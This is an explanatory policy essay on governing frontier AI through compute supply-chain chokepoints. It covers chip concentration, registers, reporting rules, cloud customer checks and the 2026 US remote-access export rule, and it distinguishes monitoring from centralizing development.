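# Monitoring AI Through Existing Compute Chokepoints versus Centralizing Frontier AI Development

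## What compute is and who controls its supply

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and it comes from specialized chips in data centers. Very few companies make those chips, and not many more own most of the data centers, so a government that wants to know who is building advanced AI, or to stop someone from building it, can start with a short list of firms. Some policy proposals would use that list to gather information and sometimes to impose limits. Others would reduce the number of developers or place them under one authority, through a worldwide cap on compute, a national project or a single international laboratory. The two kinds of proposal are easy to confuse because both rely on the same facts about hardware.

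### Training, inference and the need for so many chips

The debate is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such a model is a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called weights. During training, the developer passes vast amounts of text, images or other data through the network and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Running the trained model on new inputs, as when a chatbot replies to a user, is called inference. Both training and inference are measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses.

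The compute used in training runs has grown faster than better chips can explain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers, several of them then at OpenAI, reports that it doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. The computing that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, which is growth by a factor of roughly 40 to 90 over the same period. Developers covered most of the gap by spending more and wiring more chips together.

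They had a reason to, since researchers have found "scaling laws", regular curves along which a model's prediction error falls as compute, data and model size rise. The curves are power laws, so each further improvement requires multiplying the compute again. They predict error on the training task well, but ability at a particular job much less well. Data quality also matters. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B achieved "comparable performance" to xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer weights, because its developers cleaned up their data. "Comparable" is generous, because the survey's chart for a 2025 mathematics exam shows Olmo 3 at 78.1% and the large commercial models all above 91%.

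Developers need tens of thousands of chips because training with fewer would take too long. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so one chip would need about 3,200 years to complete a run of that size. Twenty thousand would need about two months, and longer in practice, because no cluster keeps every chip busy. The chips also have to exchange data constantly during training, so developers usually put them in one place on a very fast network. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

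Inference on a single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular product runs many copies. In 2024 the usual estimate was that most AI compute went to inference, and Amazon's cloud business put its own figure at 90%. The split is now different at the leading developers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024 research and development had taken the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rule based only on the size of a single training run therefore misses much of a leading developer's compute use.

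### From the lithography machine to the cloud customer

A chip begins as a pattern that a lithography machine prints on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that use it. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues report an argument that manufacturers could make high-end chips without them, though much less efficiently, so ASML's monopoly may not cover every way of making such chips. Extreme ultraviolet lithography is still the clearest example of a chokepoint, a step in the supply of compute with so few firms that a rule for them affects nearly everyone.

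ASML's most important customer is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC took 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Those shares cover chips of every sort, including the ones in phones and televisions. TSMC is even more dominant in AI, where it fabricates virtually every leading chip, according to Stanford HAI. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both reached the market with devices of the newest "2-nanometer" generation before TSMC. But those devices were a laptop processor and a phone chip, so they only suggest what the two firms might later supply for AI.

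The processor needs memory beside it that can deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. The leading makers of this high-bandwidth memory are SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron in the United States. Assembly firms such as ASE Group and Amkor then package and test the parts.

Nvidia designs chips and leaves the manufacturing to other companies. A new chip can do several times the work of an old one, so comparing designers requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, uses the "H100-equivalent", which is a chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, though real performance can differ from the specifications. By this measure, Nvidia's chips account for more than 60% of the world's AI compute. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and Huawei supplies a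 small but growing share.

Older sources put Nvidia's share above 90%, but they count only graphics processors for data centers, which leaves out Google's and Amazon's own designs, so the two numbers don't by themselves show a decline. In-house designs do matter, though. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that Amazon has a deal to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of its Trainium chips and that Meta announced four new generations of its own chip in March. These chips give buyers an alternative to Nvidia but hardly any alternative to TSMC, which fabricates nearly all the leading chips regardless of who designs them.

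From there the chips go into data centers, mostly those of a few very large buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that four or five customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Some of these buyers rent the machines out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud companies and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, almost certainly the three largest for AI as well. The customers at the end of the chain include OpenAI, which rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic, which rents mainly from Amazon and Google.

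### Making chips, owning them and using them

"AI is concentrated in a few hands" can mean at least three things, and the numbers differ a good deal.

Chips are the most concentrated part of the compute supply. One company manufactures nearly all the leading chips, and another designs the ones that provide well over half of their combined compute.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone owns about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself.

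The frontier developers are another group, although Google and Meta belong to both. Epoch AI's median estimates of their compute in December 2025, in H100-equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). These medians total about 6.1 million, but the ranges are wide. DeepMind's, for example, runs from 1 million to 2.5 million.

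The share of the world's compute that this represents depends on how many chips were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. If installation lags sales by one quarter, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used about 38% of them. With a lag of two quarters, the total falls to 12 million and the share rises to just over half. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that the five probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, openly available models, video and biology models, and the systems that choose what people see on Instagram.

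A rule for TSMC or Nvidia would affect almost all advanced AI compute, a rule for the five big owners would affect about 70% of it, and a rule for the five leading developers might leave most of it unaffected. An objection to one of these concentrations does not necessarily apply to the others.

The last number may change. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold each year, while the world's stock has been tripling. Epoch AI illustrates the possible effect with a simple case in which Anthropic and OpenAI together hold 20% of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the world as a whole. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. That growth would require an extraordinary amount of money, but the gap between owning and using compute could still narrow quickly. In 2026 xAI also agreed to rent an entire data center, with about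 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, and all three depend on skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the best place for a government to intervene because it has four properties that the other inputs lack or have to a lesser degree. Their ratings of each input, given below, are judgments rather than measurements.

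| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated in supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model (the output) | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Large computing clusters are detectable because they need permits, cooling and a great deal of electricity, and satellites can photograph them. One estimate found only about 140 data centers in 2023 of the size that Microsoft used to train GPT-4. Datasets and algorithms are harder to detect because they fit on a disk. But a photograph of a data center reveals little about what its computers are doing, and most large data centers do ordinary, non-AI work. To learn about a training run, a regulator needs the owner of the chips to report on its customers, which raises privacy problems.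 Detection would also get harder if developers learned to spread one run over many smaller sites.

Excludability means that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, if necessary by disconnecting the hardware. Two people cannot use the same chip's capacity at the same moment. Data and algorithms are excludable only while they stay secret, since anyone who has a copy can easily make another. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Physical goods can also be smuggled. Some chips have reached buyers targeted by US export controls, and Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates of Chinese compute.

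Chips are also quantifiable. An inspector can count them, and their speed, memory and network bandwidth appear on a specification sheet. There is no comparable measure of a research team's talent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes or training durations for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), yet outsiders can still estimate the training compute. These estimates measure effort, which correlates with what a model can do, though better algorithms keep changing the relationship.

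The fourth property is concentration in supply. It strengthens the other three because a regulator can count and follow chips far more easily when they all come from a few factories. New suppliers also cannot appear quickly. Sastry and colleagues call this concentration an empirical fact that could change, for example through China's progress toward making its own advanced chips.

The bottom row of the table explains much of the interest in acting early. Once a trained model exists, someone who steals or downloads a copy can run it on relatively little hardware, and the authorities may never find out where. Governing compute is mostly a way to act before the trained model exists. It does little about small specialized models, which can be dangerous without needing a large cluster.

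### The same facts as a harm and as a lever

A competition scholar sees high prices, long waits and dependence in this supply chain. A new AI company must either spend a fortune on chips or rent compute from firms that are building rival models. Most major developers are part of a big cloud company or partner with one. Academics have fallen far behind industry in access to compute, and some have left for industry as a result. Competition authorities in Britain and the United States have explored ways to open up these markets. A competition scholar would see a license requirement for large amounts of compute as another barrier to entry, which established firms may be able to shape to their advantage. Sastry and colleagues report this objection and list the centralization of power among the risks of their own approach.

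Safety researchers worry about what a reckless or malicious developer might do with a very capable model, and they see a supply chain with few suppliers as one that a government can monitor. Many of them would presumably accept a less concentrated industry if there were another way to see what developers do. A second company able to match TSMC would lower prices and give chip designers an alternative, but it would also be one more company whose sales someone has to track, possibly in a country with a different approach to regulation.

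## How to tell using concentration from creating it

A government can use an industry's concentration without increasing it. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines how states do this with international networks of finance and information, which tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with authority over the hubs can collect information from them (the "panopticon effect") or shut an adversary out (the "chokepoint effect"). In both cases the state uses hubs that already exist. But shutting someone out leaves fewer participants, so a policy that starts by using concentration can end up increasing it.

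Three questions help to tell the two apart when the policy concerns AI:

- Number: does the policy change how many organizations may train frontier models?
- Discretion: does it give someone new discretion over who may train them?
- Dependence: does it need the supply of compute to stay concentrated?

A policy that neither reduces the number of permitted developers nor creates new discretion only uses concentration that already exists. Reducing the number creates concentration in the ordinary sense, and new discretion creates a gatekeeper even if every developer stays in business. Dependence doesn't concentrate anything by itself, but it gives officials a reason to prefer that the industry stay as it is.

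| Policy | Number | Discretion | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, such as reports from cloud companies | No change | None over who may train | High |
| Licensing of training runs | No change until the first refusal | Yes, for the licensing agency | High |
| Compute cap | No change below the cap, and nobody may go above it | Little if the law fixes the number, more if officials can grant exceptions | High |
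| Centralized development | Falls to one | Yes, for whoever charters and runs the project | High, if others are to stay out |

"Number" here means how many organizations have permission, not how many can afford to use it. A reporting rule with expensive paperwork could drive out a small developer without forbidding it from doing anything. How often that happens depends on the cost of compliance, which the test doesn't measure.

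All four policies score high on dependence because all four require someone to find out who is training what, which is easiest with few suppliers. As Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, better algorithms, cheaper computing and training runs split across several sites are slowly making this harder. The most capable models may still come from the handful of developers with the most compute, so these trends may weaken control over older models sooner than control over the frontier. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes letting networks of small participants train capable models on consumer hardware. This depends on breaking training into pieces that such hardware can handle. If that worked at the frontier, a chip registry that covered only data centers would miss a good deal of the training.

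Policies also differ in how fast they erode the concentration they rely on. Sastry and colleagues warn that a country that can't buy chips has a strong incentive to build its own supply chain. A company that only has to report its purchases has much less reason to build one.

### Two meanings of "centralized"

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, defines centralizing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) as either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. Davidson gave a more exact definition in the note's online discussion, writing that development is centralized when "there's just one project doing pre-training", the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body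 of general data. By that definition, rules that enforce safety practices or gatekeep new training runs don't count as centralization, and Davidson thinks the best versions of an industry with several projects would include such rules.

The research note makes the same distinction. Its list of ways to govern multiple projects includes having a central body approve the training of significantly more capable AI. It also treats defense contracts and public-private partnerships as government involvement without centralization.

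The definition follows from Forethought's concerns about a single project. Such a project would have no competitors with the expertise to expose its misconduct. It would feel little commercial pressure to sell its best systems to the rest of the world, and it would probably have closer ties to the government than any one of several projects would. Requiring five developers to hold licenses doesn't produce those effects, at least while the agency keeps granting licenses.

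Davidson was replying to a commenter who had argued that "extremely involved regulations seem to effectively be centralization", because a central process would then decide who can train which models, when and by what methods. The commenter didn't oppose such a process and wanted fewer, more tightly controlled projects, reasoning that each additional one is another chance of producing a dangerous system. So the broader use of "centralization" isn't just a rhetorical device of people who dislike regulation.

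Sastry and colleagues are closer to the commenter's view on this point. They write that greater central authority over large concentrations of compute, whether to regulate it or to allocate it, "will increase centralized control" over an important economic and political resource. This can happen without any laboratories merging. Jeremy Howard, whose *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) they cite, objects to all rules on developing models, as opposed to using them, because such rules might create an imbalance of power.

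Most of this disagreement is about what "centralized" means. Davidson defines it by the number of projects, while Sastry and colleagues look at who has authority over the hardware. Five developers under one licensing agency are decentralized by his definition and subject to more central control by theirs, and both descriptions are accurate. It seems best to use "centralized development" for Davidson's case and "central control" for Sastry's, since the remedies differ. More competitors would help against a monopoly, but not against an agency that can refuse to license any of them.

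The commenter has a point about the extreme case. If an agency chose which developer trained next, how large the model would be and which methods to use, the five companies would resemble contractors on a single project. Licensing becomes hard to distinguish from centralized development when the grounds for refusal are so broad that developers no longer choose their own designs.

### Who holds the discretion

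If a measure gives people discretion, it also matters how many of them share it. Sastry and colleagues discuss "multiparty control", in which AI chips would start a large training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures. Some nuclear weapons have a comparable lock that requires more than one authorized person. Multiparty control spreads power because no single party can start a dangerous run, but it also concentrates power because each party with a veto can stop a run that all the others want. Sastry and colleagues describe the mechanism as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios.

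*Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a looser alternative in which several partly independent centers watch one another and each has its own means of intervening. Governance scholars call this arrangement polycentric. Its starting point is that no organization controls the whole chain from the model and its compute to the final application. A licensing agency with sole authority over training would change that much more than an auditor who could only publish findings.

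Companies can be gatekeepers too. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) examines proposals that place testing and release decisions close to the leading developers. It acknowledges that these developers often know the most about the risks, but finds a "structural concentration problem" in leaving final authority with them. That authority concerns the release and use of models more than permission to train them, so it differs somewhat from the discretion in the test, which cloud companies could hold. Sastry and colleagues consider another idea, in which a cloud company would provide large amounts of compute only to customers who met safety conditions, such as submitting audit results. They would prefer regulators to write the conditions, because a cloud company earns money by approving customers.

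### One paper, twelve measures

Sastry and colleagues list twelve possible uses of compute in policy, and this range probably causes confusion. Four would give governments more information through estimates from public data, mandatory reports on training compute, an international chip registry, and ways to check what chips are doing without exposing private data. Another four would change who has compute by supporting beneficial projects, redistributing compute across and within countries, speeding up or slowing down the overall pace, and starting a joint AI megaproject. The last four would enforce rules through hardware limits on compute, remote shutdown of chips, multiparty control, and conditions on cloud access.

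The paper's list includes both a reporting rule and an international megaproject, but they are not parts of one plan. Its authors "vary significantly" in their views of which measures would be desirable, if any, and they describe how each could go wrong. Anyone who cites the paper as an endorsement of a single world laboratory, or as evidence that supporters of chip monitoring want one, has misread it. On the test, mandatory reporting gets a no on both number and discretion. Multiparty control gets a yes on discretion, and the megaproject could get almost any answer, depending on its founding rules.

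### What a concentration index records

The standard economic measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A market with a single firm scores 100² = 10,000. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the US merger guidelines, treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and a rise of more than 100 points as significant.

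If five developers have shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent, the index is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. These shares are invented but realistic. Epoch AI's median estimates for the compute of the five leading developers give an index of about 2,220 if those five are the whole market.

| What happens | Shares afterward (percent) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 2,250 |
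| A reporting rule takes effect | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 2,250 |
| The smallest developer closes | 33.3, 27.8, 22.2, 16.7 | 2,654 |
| A new public laboratory takes 10 percent | 27, 22.5, 18, 13.5, 9, 10 | 1,923 |
| All five merge | 100 | 10,000 |

In the third row, the remaining developers divide the missing 10 percent in proportion to their size. The rise of about 400 points is four times the merger guidelines' threshold for a significant increase. If the largest developer bought the smallest instead, the rise would be 2 × 30 × 10 = 600 points. The reporting rule has no effect on the index as long as no developer leaves the market because of it.

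The index helps answer the question about number but is nearly useless for the one about discretion. If an agency gains the power to refuse a training run by any of the five developers, the index stays at 2,250. If a public laboratory then opens and the agency can refuse its runs too, the index falls to 1,923, which an antitrust lawyer would see as an improvement, even though the agency is still a single point of control over every developer.

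An index of concentration among developers also leaves out their suppliers. TSMC's 72.5% share of contract chipmaking alone adds more than 5,200 points to an index for that market. Monitoring through chipmakers relies on that concentration, whether five or fifty developers buy from the same factory.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a law requires a license for large training runs, and the agency has approved every application so far. The number of permitted developers hasn't changed, but the agency may have gained discretion, depending on the wording of the law. If it must license anyone who files the forms, the license is only a registration and counts as monitoring. If it may refuse, it has had discretion since the law took effect. A perfect approval record might only mean that developers who expected a refusal never applied or changed their plans first, and it doesn't reliably predict what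 the agency's next director will do.

A compute cap that applies equally to every developer can make them more equal. If the five shares above are the units of compute that each developer puts into its largest training run, a cap of 15 brings the three largest developers down to 15, and the index falls from 2,250 to about 2,041. But someone has to choose the cap and may later be able to raise it or grant exceptions, so it still involves discretion. And if the leaders trained larger models before the cap took effect and may keep using them, the cap protects their lead from later developers.

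Sastry and colleagues describe a hardware version in which chips could exchange data at full speed only within a group of fixed size, and far more slowly with chips outside it. Officials would not have to rule on individual training runs, but someone would still have to set the group size, and the engineering is unproven.

Chip quotas come in two forms that are easy to confuse. A limit on the total number of AI chips made each year would not, on its own, let a government choose who gets them, as Sastry and colleagues point out, though higher prices might push out the poorest buyers. Under a quota for each country, the few countries that control the supply chain would decide how many chips the others receive. A country with too few for a frontier training run would have no frontier developer of its own unless it could rent compute abroad. The market could still decide which companies within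 each country got the chips, so the exporting countries would have discretion over other countries but not over individual firms. They would have this discretion even if they used quotas generously, for example to reserve compute for poorer countries.

The "compute reserve" proposed in the same paper could also give governments discretion over individual firms. Governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices, then resell them or rent them out at a pace they thought safe. In one version, the reserve would treat all buyers alike by filling half of every order and holding back the rest for at least six months. But its operators could also refuse to supply buyers they hadn't vetted. Sastry and colleagues warn that the reserve might give excessive power to its member states or to the policymakers who run it.

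A public laboratory that competes with private ones is the easiest of the four cases to defend. It adds a developer, has no authority over the others, and doesn't need the chip supply to stay concentrated. It does have discretion over its own resources, and *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) points out that a public body that hands out access to closed models "relocates gatekeeping to whoever runs the cooperative". But applicants it turns away can still go to a private company, so this power is weaker than a veto over training.

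The public laboratory's size also affects concentration. In the five-developer example, the index is lowest, at about 1,837, when the laboratory has about 18% of the market. If its share exceeds roughly 37%, the market is more concentrated than before the laboratory opened, despite having one more developer.

If the competitor's founding rules barred others from doing the same work, it would become an exclusive project and the concentration index would rise to 10,000. The joint megaproject that Sastry and colleagues discuss, which others often call a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, could take either form. Some versions would only supply compute to researchers. Others would train frontier models themselves, and would centralize development only if their members did not let anyone else continue.

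## How chips and cloud services can be monitored

Monitoring compute means finding out where the chips are, who is using them and for what. Location is the easiest of the three to learn, and purpose is the hardest because the same chip can switch from training a model to answering customers' questions within a day without looking any different.

### Registers of chips

A chip register would work much like a vehicle register. The manufacturer or designer would enter each advanced chip's serial number and first buyer, and later owners would report when they sold, moved or scrapped it. A national agency or an international body could keep the register. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international version. Since TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips, a few firms could supply the first entry for almost every one.

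Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a data center has registered 10,000 chips and 5% of them have gone missing. If an inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random, the chance of finding all 60 chips in place is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of noticing a problem. Sixty checks work about as well for a site with 100,000 chips if the same share is missing. Detecting a 1% loss with the same confidence takes about 300 checks.

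A register shows that a company has 50,000 chips in one building, but not whether the chips are being used to train a model, serving customers or sitting idle. It also misses unregistered chips, such as those from a manufacturer whose government doesn't take part.

Some governments are starting to collect parts of this information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The two disclosures are more useful together, because a data center that draws far more electricity than its declared chips need probably contains undeclared chips.

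### Reports on large training runs

Developers can also report what they are about to train. The US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of the model weights and their safety test results. Owners of very large clusters, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s, had to report location and capacity. The order also told the department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

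None of these measures is in force. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it. The department had proposed the cloud rule in January 2024 and quarterly reporting by developers in September 2024, but had not finalized either.

Reports like these give officials early notice, since a developer knows the approximate size of a training run before it starts. They also include information that satellite images and customs records cannot provide, such as how well a company guards its weights. Their weakness is that developers measure their own computing use. A cloud company's separate report would provide a check, but a developer that trains in its own data centers, as Google does, has no outside cloud company to file one.

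### Customer checks

Banks have to establish who really owns an account before they open it, and "know your customer" rules would require cloud companies to do the same. The company would record a large customer's identity and ownership, then either keep the file for inspectors or report certain customers to the government. Officials would learn who was renting the chips, which a register of chip owners doesn't show, but not what the customer was doing with them.

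The named customer may also be acting for someone else, perhaps openly. A firm might rent chips, train a model and deliver it to a client the cloud company has never heard of. A check meant to identify the final user therefore has to cover the customer's own customers, and each extra step costs more, intrudes further on privacy and relies on someone with less reason to cooperate.

### Working out what the chips are doing

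A cloud provider can use its existing billing records to calculate a ceiling on a customer's training compute, without looking at any code or data. For example, ten thousand H100s rented for 30 days can perform at most about 5 × 10^25 operations, even in fast 8-bit arithmetic, so a customer billed for that much can't have completed a 10^26 FLOP training run on those chips.

Cloud providers can use usage records to guess whether a customer is training a model or serving one to users. A conventional training run keeps a fixed group of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic among all of them. Serving a popular product involves many small groups of chips, and the load rises and falls with the time of day. A provider could use these patterns to identify customers who are probably training models, and report only those customers to a regulator.

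Newer training methods make training harder to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Producing those attempts is inference, and Dean and Larsen (2026) count it that way in the accounting scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. An outsider who sees a lot of inference therefore can't rule out that the company is building a more capable model without seeing its internal records.

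### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its detailed scenarios of AI development, wants outside auditors to see those records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed on November 10 that frontier companies regularly report how they divide their compute among purposes such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Dean and Larsen published a procedure a week later.

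A company would first log every job with its chip-hours, chip type, time and responsible person or account. For research jobs, it would also record the code and datasets. For inference jobs, it would record the model, the amount of text processed and, unless the customer had a no-retention agreement, the transcript. The company would then convert its different chips to a common unit and classify the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify them.

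In a hypothetical example from Dean and Larsen, research that makes models more capable takes 64% of compute. Serving customers takes 19%, plus another 2% whose output feeds back into training. Monitoring for misuse takes 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle.

This kind of monitoring depends almost entirely on how capabilities research is defined. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and concede that the term is hard to define precisely. To let an auditor check its labels, the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that category's compute were mislabeled, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled project, though the auditor would still have to recognize it from the description.

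Dean and Larsen don't think this basic procedure is good enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This is an estimate for a system that nobody has yet run at a frontier company. It also assumes that auditors can confirm that the visible compute follows the claimed allocation and establish that there is no hidden compute elsewhere. Lifland identifies both as essential. Dean and Larsen worry most about compute outside the company's own accounts and capabilities work labeled as something else, which can both happen without anyone telling an outright lie.

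With a 6% error, the disclosures would be much better at verifying a company's overall priorities than at ruling out one secret project. Dean and Larsen illustrate a deliberate slowdown with a company that cuts capabilities research from about two thirds of its compute to 20%, and a 6% error would hardly obscure that cut. But 6% of OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025 is more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in under two weeks at full speed.

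They are monitoring in the strict sense, since the company still decides what to train, but Lifland openly proposes them as a first step toward "pacing", deliberately delaying more capable AI, for instance through a cap on research compute. He also argues that they would be needed to enforce almost any restriction short of switching the chips off, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that no auditor sees. A register of chip sales would help with this by showing the auditor how many chips the company should have.

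Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, and later in financial filings or another channel where false statements carry real liability.

### The US rule on rented compute

While these disclosures are still a proposal, the United States has adopted a rule that uses customer checks on a large scale. US export controls already kept companies based in China from buying the most advanced American chips, but many of these companies rented them in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

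BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on November 19. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center they know provides, or will provide, a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes, including China. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is based there. BIS treats a later change of use as a new transfer, so a data center that takes on such a customer after installing its chips also needs a license.

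The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is therefore roughly 760 H100s, the figure that the newsletter ChinaTalk reports. The 2023 order's threshold for reporting a cluster was more than a hundred times higher.

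Suppliers must find out how a foreign data center screens its customers, including their direct and indirect owners. If the data center can't or won't answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the duty extends to customers' customers, because the rule also covers a data center whose client trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Many existing contracts give the data center no right to that information.

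Data centers that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then won't be enough. Shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive under the old rules. The public can comment until January 19, but the rule applies in the meantime.

The rule also covers advanced chips sent to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, regardless of the customer. It combines monitoring with licensing as follows.

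| Situation | Requirement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign data center gives covered companies more than 12 million units of compute | License, decided case by case | Licensing |
| Advanced chips go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | License | Licensing |
| Chips go to those five countries for a company with a US headquarters or ultimate parent | Monthly reports instead of the country license | Monitoring |
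| A data center's compute for covered companies serves only "commercial recommender systems" | Report to BIS instead of the data center license | Monitoring |
| A supplier deals with a foreign data center | Questions about its customers | Monitoring in support of licensing |

Online shops and social media companies use commercial recommender systems to rank or suggest products and content. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate new content, but telling the two uses apart requires a kind of workload classification that is difficult from outside. The distinction matters a great deal in practice. ChinaTalk reports that the operator of the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance.

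The rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. The rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for chips that the government never enforced. Holland & Knight notes in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that the repeal also removes a control on exporting model weights. American policy therefore relies even more on controlling hardware.

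This rule is clearly licensing by the test for discretion, because BIS decides case by case and, according to ChinaTalk, has stated no factors for its decisions. But that discretion applies to foreign data centers and their customers, so an American developer training a model in Texas doesn't need permission under the rule.

BIS may not have the legal authority for all of it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, and that the bill has not become law. Yet BIS now says its 2023 rules already prohibited the practice, which will probably surprise many companies in the region, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

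The other doubt is how well the rule would be enforced. ChinaTalk models the rule's effect as a delay in when Chinese companies reach a given amount of compute in large clusters. Each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so stopping half would add five or six months. Leaks, generous licensing or a broad reading of the recommender exemption would all shorten the delay.

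### How long the lever can last

Better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, for a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours. This is roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the threshold in the 2023 order, yet the model was competitive with much of the frontier in early 2025. A developer with 760 of these chips could do the same training in about five months, so even a very low limit doesn't prevent a patient developer from reaching the capabilities of a few years ago.

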